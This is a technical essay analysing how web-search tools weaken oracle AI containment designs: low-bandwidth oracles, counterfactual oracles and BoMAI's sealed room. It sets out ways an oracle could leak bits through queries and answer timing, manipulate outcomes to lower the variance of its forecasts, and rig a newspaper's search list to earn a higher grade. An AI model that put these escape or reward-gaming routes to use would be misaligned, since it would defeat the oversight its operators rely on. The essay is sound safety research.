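Armstrong tested a case that breaks this condition. He trained a small neural network to pick the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn at random from 26 named A to Z. Company B had an expected profit of 22 and company C of 21. In one version of the test, naming C raised its profit by 10 and naming B lowered its profit by 10. If B and C are the two strongest companies on the list, B is the top answer as long as the oracle stays silent. But B would make only 12 if the oracle named it, while C would make 31, so the oracle earns more by naming C, which partly decides the outcome instead of predicting it.

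Sometimes an oracle could give any of several answers and be right. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle says 10 per cent, investors stay away, and if it says 90 per cent, they fund her. Either answer would prove accurate, so the oracle's choice between them determines the startup's chances. Heitzig wants to remove that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. In his example, a rule that treats all the self-fulfilling values alike gives every probability from 10 to 90 per cent, which removes the choice but tells the founder very little.

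Tool calls make top answer preserving questions harder to find. Suppose Alice asks which of five small software projects will get the most page visits this month, and she neither shares the answer nor acts on it. The question would be top answer preserving if the oracle couldn't open web pages. But if it opens pages on the projects' live sites, each one may count as a visit. In a close race, it could open one project's pages a few dozen times and then name that project. Heitzig's rule wouldn't prevent this, because it fixes only what the oracle reports, not which pages it opens.

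With tool calls, the best answer would have to stay the same whatever requests the oracle sends. Alice can judge fairly well whether she would act on an answer, but she knows much less about what remote servers do with a request.

### The safety argument with requests added

In the original argument, the oracle makes a single choice from $L$. If it sends $n$ requests first, its output is the whole sequence

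$$(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n, o),$$

where $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the requests and $o$ is the answer. If each request has $m$ options, there are $|L| \times m^n$ possible outputs, and together they can carry up to $\log_2 |L| + n \log_2 m$ bits.

If an oracle can follow five links before answering "yes" or "no", and every page has ten links, it has $2 \times 10^5 = 200{,}000$ possible outputs, which can carry about 17.6 bits. The limit on the answer covers only one of those bits.

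The table shows how much this would help Eve find a 20-bit key if she could see everything the oracle sent.

| What the oracle chooses | Possible outputs | Bits, at most | Keys left for Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 524,288 |
| One of 32 answers | 32 | 5 | 32,768 |
| Yes or no, after five choices among ten links | 200,000 | 17.6 | about 5 |
| Yes or no, after six choices among ten links | 2,000,000 | 20.9 | 1 |
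| Yes or no, after one 100-character query | $2^{601}$ | 601 | 1 |

The 20-bit key is only there to keep the arithmetic simple. If the shortest dangerous message were 100 bits long, five link choices would leave Eve far short of it. Armstrong's example of a million projects suggests that he would accept nearly 20 bits in some cases. A few link choices therefore don't necessarily break the design. A free-text query is much more likely to break it, because it can carry much more information.

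Eve would also need to see the requests, whereas in Armstrong's version she only needs to see what Alice receives. A site's server receives all five choices if all five links lead to its pages, but if the links lead to five unrelated sites, each owner sees only one choice. The combined figure is therefore an upper limit on what any one receiver learns. To rely on a lower figure, a builder would have to show that the receivers don't share what they see.

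### Vetting every request

A short list also protects Alice in a simpler way, because she can read every entry before the oracle chooses. Reading 32 answers takes a few minutes. For the oracle with five link choices, checking one combination a minute would take about 417 eight-hour days. She also couldn't start checking before the search began, because each page's links appear only when the page loads, and the next page depends on which link the oracle follows.

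Checking each link separately would be faster, but it would miss any harmful message that individually harmless links might spell out together.

If people approved a fixed list of requests in advance, they could at least calculate the most information those requests could carry. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes a gate between a language model and its tools that refuses any call outside a declared set $D$. He calculates that each call can carry at most $\log_2(|D| + 1)$ bits, where the extra option is a refusal. If $D$ contains ten calls, the limit is about 3.5 bits per call. Eight calls in a row allow about 214 million possible sequences, or 27.7 bits.

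But the entries in Metere's set are kinds of permission, such as access to the network. If one entry were "search the web", the oracle could still write any query. His figure limits what leaves the system only if each entry also fixes the exact words and address of the request.

Another AI system might do the vetting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions. The surrounding software can also use this Predictor as a guard, withholding an output if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. A builder could check every search query the same way.

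The result would no longer be a capacity guarantee, because it would depend on the guard being honest and accurate. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but their argument covers only the Predictor. They let the surrounding software call other tools, and they leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside the paper's scope.

### The smallest dangerous message for each receiver

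If Alice limits only the length of the answer, the oracle can put a longer message into a request. The combined length of all its requests and the answer therefore has to stay below $|K|$.

Alice's estimate of $K$ may also be wrong for the new receivers. She made it with a person in mind who acts on what the oracle writes, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI system can also affect the world through a software tool, a communication interface or an organisation's workflow. Software may need a much shorter message because it doesn't have to be convinced. If the oracle can choose among ten links, and one is so badly built that opening it deletes a page, choosing that link takes only 3.3 bits.

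Deleting a page is much less serious than escaping, and most sites don't work this way. But a limit based on $K$ has to use the smallest dangerous message across all receivers, and a builder who gives an oracle web access doesn't know what all the receivers are.

Without tools, an oracle has to settle on one answer before seeing how anyone reacts. If it can search the web, it can adjust each request after reading the last result. A message that would be too short to work without this feedback might then be long enough, just as a salesperson who can hear a customer's doubts needs fewer words than a leaflet that has to address every possible doubt.

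### Does it matter if nobody reads the requests?

Some of the bits that leave the oracle may be less dangerous than the argument so far has assumed. Alice estimated $K$ for a person who reads the answer, gives it some weight and has the power to release the oracle. Nobody reads most requests, which go to machines that match words to pages. A site owner who didn't know the code also couldn't interpret a series of link choices, and ordinary site owners, unlike Eve, aren't looking for a hidden key. The oracle might send 17.6 bits and affect only whether Alice hears "yes" or "no".

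There is a way to make this objection precise. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much difference a system's choice of actions can make to what happens. For a fixed starting state $s_0$, it considers the probability of each outcome $y$ after each sequence of actions $\alpha$:

$$W[\alpha, y] = \Pr(Y = y \mid s_0, \alpha).$$

Empowerment is the most information that the choice of $\alpha$ can carry into the outcome. If the outcomes of all 200,000 outputs differed only in Alice's "yes" or "no", the oracle's empowerment would be one bit. By that measure, tool calls would not weaken the limit on the answer at all.

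For today's assistants the objection is probably right most of the time, since the known routes from a search query to a lasting effect are slow and weak. Guaranteeing that it holds is much harder, because a builder would need to know the outcome of every possible sequence of requests, including queries that nobody has ever sent. The result also depends on which outcomes the builder measures. If $Y$ records only what Alice does, a change to somebody's website doesn't register.

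Armstrong's design assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that can find an argument to persuade Alice, so a builder who accepts that assumption can't consistently rely on the oracle being unable to write a query that gets someone's attention. Search queries go unread partly because the people and programs that write them aren't trying to be noticed. A site owner who skims past "newsletter software pricing" in a report might stop at a query that contains her own name and an accusation.

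This reply also has a limit, because the objection succeeds if no request the oracle could send would have a useful effect on any receiver. For example, if a server returns its results and then deletes the query unread, even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't influence anyone by rewording the query. To show that the requests are actually dangerous, a critic would have to assume, as in the escape model, that at least one request would have such an effect and that the oracle can find it.

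Nobody has established either case. But anyone offering a guarantee must rule out every harmful request, and a single overlooked receiver would break it. A builder could instead argue that a particular oracle is too weak to exploit its requests. That may be reasonable, but whether the limit works would then depend on how capable the oracle is, and Armstrong designed the limit to avoid that dependence.

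### One budget for everything the oracle sends

A repaired limit would count every bit the oracle sends, in its requests and its answer together. If $m_i$ is the number of options for request $i$, the builder would require

$$\log_2 |L| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 m_i \leq B,$$

where the budget $B$ is well below the length of the smallest dangerous message for any receiver. The options have to include everything an outsider could observe, such as the words, the address and the timing. If the oracle can stop searching early, this counts as well. Letting it follow anywhere from zero to five links, instead of exactly five, raises the number of possible outputs from 200,000 to 222,222.

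Suppose the budget is 20 bits. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, and five choices among ten links take 16.6, which doesn't leave enough for a sixth. The oracle could instead choose three queries from an approved list of 32, which would take 15 bits and leave room for one link. If it wrote its own query, the budget would run out after three characters. The budget would also have to cover any other oracle that could combine its short messages with this one's.

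Reading a page doesn't count against the limit, however long the page is, and neither does a search if ordinary software always runs it with Alice's exact question as the query.

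## Does an oracle rewarded only for unread answers stay safe?

An oracle that earns reward only for unread answers has no reason to slant them. Its answers stay honest when it can search the web, but it can now gain by sending queries that make the outcome easier to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this design, the counterfactual oracle, alongside the low-bandwidth oracle. It suits questions with too many possible answers to put on a short list, such as what a company's share price will be in three months.

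### Reward from hidden answers

Each time someone asks a question, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down immediately, before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from people permanently, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event. An automated system then stores the answer, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer came.

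Write $F$ for the quantity in question, $o$ for the oracle's answer and $E$ for the erasure event. Let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o).$$

Here $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the value it really expects. A common one is the squared error with a minus sign, $-(F-o)^2$. Its expected value in an erased episode splits into two parts:

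$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\right] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \left(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\right)^2.$$

The variance, $\mathrm{Var}$, is the average squared distance of $F$ from its mean, so it measures how unpredictable $F$ is. The second part measures how far the answer is from the value the oracle expects. If the oracle can't change the variance, it does best by answering $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, which makes the second part zero.

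This only works if the answer doesn't move $F$, as a forecast that people read can do. In an erased episode nobody reads it, so

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

The proof depends on this equation, which also explains why the oracle gains nothing by writing an escape message. In an erased episode, nobody sees the message and it scores badly as a forecast, while in any other episode the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero.

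The design requires an automated scorer that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate. The scorer must also be able to check the outcome, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. And people must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people read it, the profit is 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the profit the oracle predicted. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the profit of whichever company they named, using only erased episodes.

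The oracle's average squared error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts that people read. If a company would make 6 when the oracle gave no forecast, the oracle learns to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, investors react, and the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. If users asked about all 26 companies equally often, a perfectly trained oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 on the answers people read, or a typical miss of more than 4.

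An oracle rewarded for answers that are read would predict 10.5 instead. That forecast would come true, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, but the oracle would have helped cause the profit it predicted. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its forecast is wrong when people read it.

Heitzig considers it a basic flaw that the oracle's answers are conditional on going unread. Someone who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes what would have happened if they hadn't read it. This matters a lot for share prices but hardly at all for the weather. The objection concerns the design's usefulness and does not weaken the argument that it is safe.

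The safety argument has a different weak point, which the experiment couldn't expose because the network could affect a company's profit only through its forecast, its single output.

### A query leaves in every episode

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A system has an incentive to influence something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. An ordinary question-answering system therefore has an incentive to influence the world, because its answer affects the world and the state of the world affects its reward.

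A counterfactual oracle can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. The reward can depend on the world only when nobody reads the answer, and then the answer can't affect the world.

Now let the oracle send a query $q$ and read the result $r$ before it answers. The draw can hide the answer from people, but the search company receives the query either way. In an erased episode there is now an arrow from the query to the world and another from the world to the reward, so the oracle has both the incentive and the ability. In the terms of the proof, $F$ may depend on $q$, and nothing guarantees that

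$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, q) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

The answer itself remains honest. Whatever the oracle has sent and read, nobody sees $o$ in an erased episode, so the oracle still does best by reporting the value it now expects. That leaves only the variance in its expected score. Under squared error, the best it can reach with a given query is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E, q, r)\right],$$

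averaged over the results the query might bring. In the original proof the oracle couldn't change the variance of $F$. Here it can reduce the variance by finding out more about $F$, or by making $F$ more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The oracle doesn't know in advance in which episodes the draw will hide its answer, so it sends the same kinds of query in all of them. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle still sends manipulative queries in the other 99 episodes, even though it gets no reward for them.

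### Two queries with the same reward

Suppose a small firm is bidding for a contract and has an even chance of winning. It will make $10 million if it wins and nothing if it loses, so $F$ is either 10 or 0. If the oracle doesn't search, its best answer is 5. That answer is always off by 5, so the variance is 25 and the expected score is $-25$.

One possible query finds a page that indicates the right outcome 90 per cent of the time. If the page points to a win the oracle answers 9, and if it points to a loss the oracle answers 1. Nine times in ten it is off by 1, and one time in ten it is off by 9, which leaves a variance of

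$$0.9 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 9^2 = 9.$$

Another query gives the oracle no information but somehow reaches the people who award the contract and raises the firm's chance of winning to 90 per cent. The oracle answers 9. Again it is off by 1 nine times in ten and by 9 otherwise, so the variance is 9 and the expected score is $-9$, the same as for the look-up. If this query could raise the firm's chance to 95 per cent, the variance would be only 4.75 and the oracle's expected score would be higher than for the look-up.

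The second query is invented, and its effect is far stronger than any effect anyone has traced to a real search. For many questions, no query can influence the outcome. An oracle can't change tomorrow's rainfall by searching, for example, so its best query for predicting rainfall is the most informative one.

But the oracle can both gather information and interfere. Some variance remains after it has looked up everything useful about the contract, and then even a query with a very slight effect on the outcome would add to the expected reward. Heitzig mentions a preference for more predictable worlds as one hidden goal an oracle might acquire, and in this example the oracle learns that preference from the reward itself.

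### Why another scoring rule wouldn't help

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that, without this assumption, a proper scoring rule can reward an expert for manipulating the world with a forecast.

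Changing the scoring rule can fix some of this. Chan describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive in his model. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that remain accurate after they are announced. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast has bounded influence, they could design rules under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to such a forecast. They proved this impossible for more than two outcomes.

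In that work, the forecast itself affects the outcome. The counterfactual oracle already deals with that by hiding the forecast, but its query can still affect the outcome, and a scoring rule uses only $F$ and $o$. When the look-up in the contract example points to a win, the oracle answers 9 and the firm wins nine times in ten. A query that makes a win 90 per cent likely leads to the same answer and the same odds, so it earns the same expected score. Similarly, a look-up that points to a loss earns the same expected score as a query that makes a loss 90 per cent likely. Under any scoring rule, the look-up's expected score is therefore the average of the two manipulative queries' expected scores, so at least one of those queries has an expected score at least as high as the look-up's.

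The choice of scoring rule can make things worse. One proper scoring rule produced by Armstrong and O'Rourke's general recipe is $2Fo - o^2$. It differs from $-(F-o)^2$ only by the term $F^2$, which they point out the oracle has no influence over. With a search tool, it may have some. The table shows the expected scores for the contract.

| What the oracle does | Expected score under $-(F-o)^2$ | Expected score under $2Fo - o^2$ |
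|---|---|---|
| Sends no query | −25 | 25 |
| Looks up the outcome, right 90% of the time | −9 | 41 |
| Makes a win 90% likely | −9 | 81 |
| Makes a loss 90% likely | −9 | 1 |

An oracle that can't affect who gets the contract would give the same answers under either formula. If it can affect the outcome, the first formula rewards it equally for causing a win or a loss, while the second rewards it nearly twice as much for causing a win as for finding out the result. A builder who chose the second formula for its neater algebra would give the oracle an incentive to influence who gets the contract.

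### Months for a query to take effect

Erased episodes also last longer than ordinary ones, which end as soon as the oracle has answered. An erased episode continues until the automated system has the value of $F$. If the question is about a share price in three months, a query from the first day has three months to take effect, and the effect still counts towards the reward. The known ways for a query to change a web page are slow, but a long episode gives them time to work.

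The oracle might also keep searching after it has answered. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes contrast two aims a forecasting system could have. It could try to be as accurate as possible by its expectations at the time of the forecast, or it could try to have been right once the outcome is known. A system with the second aim that had answered "9" would use any later opportunity to help the firm win. Training data without such opportunities can't show which aim a system has.

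A builder can prevent this by disconnecting the search tool once the oracle has answered. Queries sent before then could still affect the outcome, though they would have less time to do so if the question were about something settled sooner. They couldn't change a past outcome, such as last year's rainfall. But the scorer takes its value of $F$ from a source that the builder named in advance, and if that source is a public web page, a query might change the figure recorded there.

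### A world where requests only return results

If the builder could score the oracle in a world where its requests return results and have no other effect, informative queries would still raise its reward but manipulative ones wouldn't. This idea is easy to state using two existing models of the counterfactual oracle. Neither model includes requests, so the versions below that add them are inferred from that work, not proposed in it.

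*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this setup as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and the world reacts. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads the answer, and the oracle's reward depends only on this copy. The oracle can influence the actual world, but that doesn't increase its reward.

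We can add a query to the diagram with two arrows. One goes from the query to its result, which the oracle reads before it answers. The other goes from the query to the state of the world, but only in the actual copy. The oracle then gains from any information in the result about the counterfactual copy. It gains nothing from the query's effects on site owners, rankings or the people who award contracts, because the query never reaches them in the copy that determines the oracle's reward.

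Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, instead used two separate models. The learning world represents reality, where the system records what happens. The system uses this record to build a planning world, which its designers deliberately make inaccurate in one way: the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays that answer in the real world. Answers are therefore erased only inside the model, and people can read every real answer.

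The same trick would work on paper for requests. The servers in the planning world would return pages as usual, but they would keep no log, count no visit and add no line to anyone's search statistics. Write $F_0$ for the value of $F$ in such a world. The oracle would choose its query and its answer to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(F_0, o)\right].$$

In the contract example, the look-up still earns $-9$. The query that makes a win 90 per cent likely now earns $-25$, the same as no query, because in the altered world the firm still has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

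The real queries would still go out and might still change things. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) studies this kind of repair in general. Its method rewards a system only for effects that reach its goal by permitted routes. In one simulation, a recommendation system normally gains by making its users' tastes more predictable. Under the new objective it no longer gained from this, and the tastes drifted less. Some drift remained, as it did even when the recommendations were completely random.

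Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are mild, which they say is hard to prove. It seems reasonable to hope that the effects of an oracle's queries are mild. A query that the oracle picks only for its information should do about as much damage as one from a curious person, which is usually none, though this may not hold if the oracle sends millions of queries.

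### What building it would take

Nobody can observe $F_0$ after a real query has gone out. In the original design, the builder hides the answer, waits, and sees what happens when nobody reads it. But the builder can't hide a live query from the server that answers it. When the contract is awarded, the scorer can see who won after the query, but not who would have won without it.

Farquhar and colleagues faced the same problem. Experiments generally can't isolate the effects a designer wants to reward unless those effects occur within a single time step. So they suggest that the designer simulate what would have happened under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how things usually develop, or assume that the sensitive part of the world stays as it is now. For an oracle, the default might be to send no query. The simulation would then have to predict how the contract turns out without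 the query, and a builder who could do that reliably would have little need for the oracle.

Holtman describes a milder version of the problem in his own design. The oracle has to predict what happens when people see only blank screens, but if people always see its answers, it has no records of blank screens to learn from. He interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as experiments that supply the missing examples. He also suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned as little about the present question as they would have from a blank screen. By analogy, an oracle could learn how contracts turn out from periods when it sent no queries about them. It would still need to know what a query would have returned then.

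Stored pages could supply that. In an erased episode, software inside the system's boundary could answer the oracle's requests from saved copies, so neither the query nor the answer would get out. No query could then change $F$, and the original proof would apply again, with the search results as extra information for the forecast. In other episodes the oracle could search the live web, where it would get no reward whatever it did.

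This version doesn't need a simulation of the outside world, but it does need saved pages recent and complete enough to stand in for live ones. If the oracle could tell saved pages from live ones, it would know when it could earn no reward, and the reward would no longer guide how it searches in those cases. With a collection that good, live searches might also add too little to be worth the trouble.

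### What the training teaches

All of this assumes that the finished oracle tries to maximise the reward its builder wrote down. Rubi and Johannes question that assumption. They mostly discuss an oracle trained on historical data, in which none of its forecasts affected an outcome. Such an oracle might learn to predict the world as it will be once people have read the forecast, or as it would be without one. Both kinds of oracle get identical scores in training, so the data don't determine which one the builder gets.

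Training on erased episodes should help, because the oracle learns from real cases in which its answer stayed hidden. Rubi and Johannes doubt that the answers will stay hidden, since people want them and may ask the same question again in other words. They also warn that nobody can check a prediction about a counterfactual world from outside, so training may favour an inaccurate version of that world that is easy to predict. This is a serious problem if the oracle plans in a world where requests have no effects, because its own model would then supply the value that determines its score.

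The same ambiguity applies to how an oracle chooses its queries. It might learn to send the query that gives it the most information, or the one that will leave it with the smallest error. If no query in training can affect an outcome, both rules lead to the same searches and the same reward. They differ only when some query does affect an outcome, and then live training rewards the second rule.

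Rubi and Johannes give one reason for optimism. A system that reports its honest probabilities has less to compute than one that works out which report would score best, so training may be more likely to find the honest system. This argument is probably weaker for queries. An oracle can report what it believes without comparing the consequences of different reports, but to choose one query out of thousands it needs some standard for comparing them.

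*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similarly mixed assessment of a related method, which asks a predictive model about a world where nobody sees its predictions. The paper describes the method as significant progress towards a predictor that does not account for its own influence, but is generally pessimistic about it, partly because a model that has goals beyond its current prediction might have other incentives to manipulate the world.

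Bengio and colleagues avoid rewarding the wrong rule by keeping live outcomes out of training. Their Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after its release may affect its training. The developers may not even use such outcomes to choose between saved versions of the model. If a query won the firm its contract, the model that sent it would not be rewarded, and the outcome could appear only as an ordinary record in a later model's training data.

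The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. This argument assumes that predictors capable of serious, coordinated harm are very rare among all those with a given level of accuracy, and that training doesn't favour them. The paper defends both assumptions informally.

A counterfactual oracle with live search would break Bengio and colleagues' rule, starting with its first erased episode, because it learns from outcomes that its own queries may have changed.

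## Does ending the episode before anything gets out still work?

A timing guarantee fails once the oracle can search. The guarantee depends on every effect the oracle has on the outside world coming too late to change its score, but search requests go out and results come back while the oracle can still earn reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a crude version, in which people switch the oracle off before anyone sees its answer. They found this safe but useless, because an oracle that nobody grades has no incentive to answer well. Cohen and colleagues solved that problem in their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), by locking the grader in with the oracle.

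### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room. At each step it prints a text of limited length on a screen, and a human operator types back another text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step has a reward of 0. Each episode also has a time limit.

The safety argument has four steps:

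1. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all of that episode's reward.
4. So it can't increase that reward by affecting the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues include a human operator because nobody knows how to write a program that can grade, say, a research plan. The operator isn't there as a guard. The argument would hold even if the operator believed everything on the screen, because the operator can't act on any of it outside until the episode is over.

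The second step needs a very well sealed room. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If sensors detect air leaking into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, and note that a typical person blocks one every few years.

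They claim only that builders of such a room could keep what the operator sends out during an episode below some chosen number of bits, not that the room would let out nothing. A search tool would let out up to 600 bits with each 100-character query.

### What the theorem adds

The four steps describe the real room, but BoMAI acts on a model of the world learned from experience. That model could predict every observation correctly and still be wrong about where reward comes from. For example, it might treat reward as whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the past as well as the correct one. But it would give BoMAI an incentive to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters the memory.

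Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use to favour the correct model. BoMAI starts, before it has any evidence, by giving each model a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events within an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each extra unit of memory halves the weight. A model of the sealed room can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

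They call a model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused in the same episode. The safety theorem rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption: every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Write $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ for the model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode $i$. The theorem is

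$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\left[\exists\, i_0 \;\; \forall\, i > i_0 : \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1.$$

If the penalty is harsh enough, BoMAI will almost certainly reach an episode after which it always plans with a benign model. This is because its model eventually becomes accurate, and a harsh penalty makes it very likely that the model eventually needs no more memory than the true one. Under the assumption, any model that meets both conditions is benign.

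The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard and found that successful systems tended to use larger neural networks for larger tasks. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

The theorem is also only asymptotic, as the paper's title states, so a builder can't use it to identify the first safe episode. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, especially since a human mentor controls some of the early episodes and could demonstrate it. But nobody can run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

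### An hour with a search tool

Cohen and colleagues disconnected their computer from the outside world, so their theorem doesn't cover a room with a search tool. Adding a search tool makes the second step of their argument false.

Suppose an episode lasts an hour, and the operator asks what people in a certain town are most worried about this week. The local newspaper's website has an automatically updated list of the day's most common searches on the site. At the start of the hour, five topics are nearly tied. An honest answer would have to be vague, and the operator would give it a score of 0.6.

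| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The door locks and the operator asks the question |
| 5 | The oracle searches the newspaper's site for "tap water" thirty times |
| 20 | The site updates its list, and "tap water" is now at the top |
| 25 | The oracle searches again and gets the new list |
| 50 | The oracle reports that people worry most about tap water, and cites the list |
| 60 | The operator checks the list, gives the report 0.9, and leaves |

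The oracle has gained 0.3 by changing the evidence for its own answer. Residents who visit the site may start to worry about their water. The oracle has no reason to correct the list, because nothing that happens after minute 60 affects its reward.

This example is invented and needs a website that counts repeated searches from one source, but it is enough to break the theorem's assumption. The true reward now depends on an outside event that the oracle caused, so even a perfectly accurate model isn't benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then require the true model to use more memory than itself, which is impossible. A harsher memory penalty wouldn't help, because the oracle would correctly believe that it can gain by changing the list.

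Part of the guarantee still holds, because the oracle gains nothing from an effect that comes back after the episode ends. A site owner who rewrites a page after reading her search statistics would rarely finish within the hour, so the oracle would have little reason to try to influence her. Shorter episodes rule out more effects. A ten-minute episode would have ended before the newspaper updated its list, but it would also have left little time for research. Some software responds within a second, so any episode long enough for a useful search still leaves time for some effects to come back.

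A search tool also weakens Cohen and colleagues' answer to the worry that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They don't consider this extremely dangerous, partly because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. An oracle with a search tool wouldn't need the operator's help if one of its requests could do the harm. It would still have to find such a request, and there may not be one if the tool only searches and follows existing links.

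### Reading a page and changing it

Reading about the outside world during an episode doesn't in itself give the oracle a reason to influence it. Write $W_0$ for the outside world as it would be without the oracle's requests, and $W(q_1)$ for the world after its first query, $q_1$. Suppose the result of a second query, $q_2$, is

$$r_2 = g(W_0, q_2),$$

where $g$ stands for whatever the search engine does to find a result. The oracle then chooses which part of the world to look at, but it can't change what it finds there. It may earn more reward by choosing a better query, which is what the builder wants. The informal argument fails only if the result is

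$$r_2 = g(W(q_1), q_2)$$

and the first query has changed something that the second one picks up.

Pages can also change during the hour for other reasons. If a water main burst at minute 12 and hundreds of residents searched for "tap water", the oracle would see the same list at minute 25 and could earn the same 0.9. This wouldn't undermine the argument, because the oracle didn't cause the change. But the operator sees only the list, so they couldn't tell whether the oracle had caused the change.

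The theorem is stricter than the informal argument. When the oracle requests a page that hasn't changed for ten years, the server's response still counts as an outside event caused by the oracle's action. If the page helps the oracle earn reward, the true model isn't benign, even though the oracle has only read something. To keep the theorem, a builder would need a definition of "benign" that allows the oracle to read from the outside world but not change it, and a new proof based on that definition.

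*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a partial precedent, a version of BoMAI that tries to improve the operator's forecasts. This version reads a log of which past forecast events happened and predicts how the log will continue. It assumes its actions can't affect the log, so it doesn't try to rig it. A builder might make an oracle treat web pages the same way, as text it can select but not alter. But that assumption would be false whenever a request changed a page, and the oracle could then do damage without intending to. Cohen and colleagues also kept their forecasting version in the box. They write that without the box, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

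The operator could restore the original timing by carrying the oracle's queries out of the room at the end of an episode and typing in the results at the start of the next. No query would then leave until the reward was final. But each round of searching would take a whole episode, and the operator would have to grade the queries by how useful they looked, before seeing the results. Loading documents into the room in advance would avoid the wait.

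### Fixed delivery times and refusals

An oracle can also send information by choosing when to answer. If it can say "yes" or "no" in any of 60 minutes, or not answer at all, it has 121 options and can send up to 6.9 bits. To prevent this, a builder can hold every answer until a fixed time. A commenter under *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post about getting useful work from an untrustworthy oracle, assumes that any sensible builder would do so.

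Even with a fixed delivery time, the oracle can answer "yes", answer "no" or not answer. These three options can carry up to 1.58 bits per question, more than the single bit the builder intended. The same commenter points out that an oracle can send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and wonders whether it could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte", which would take about 8,000 questions to send.

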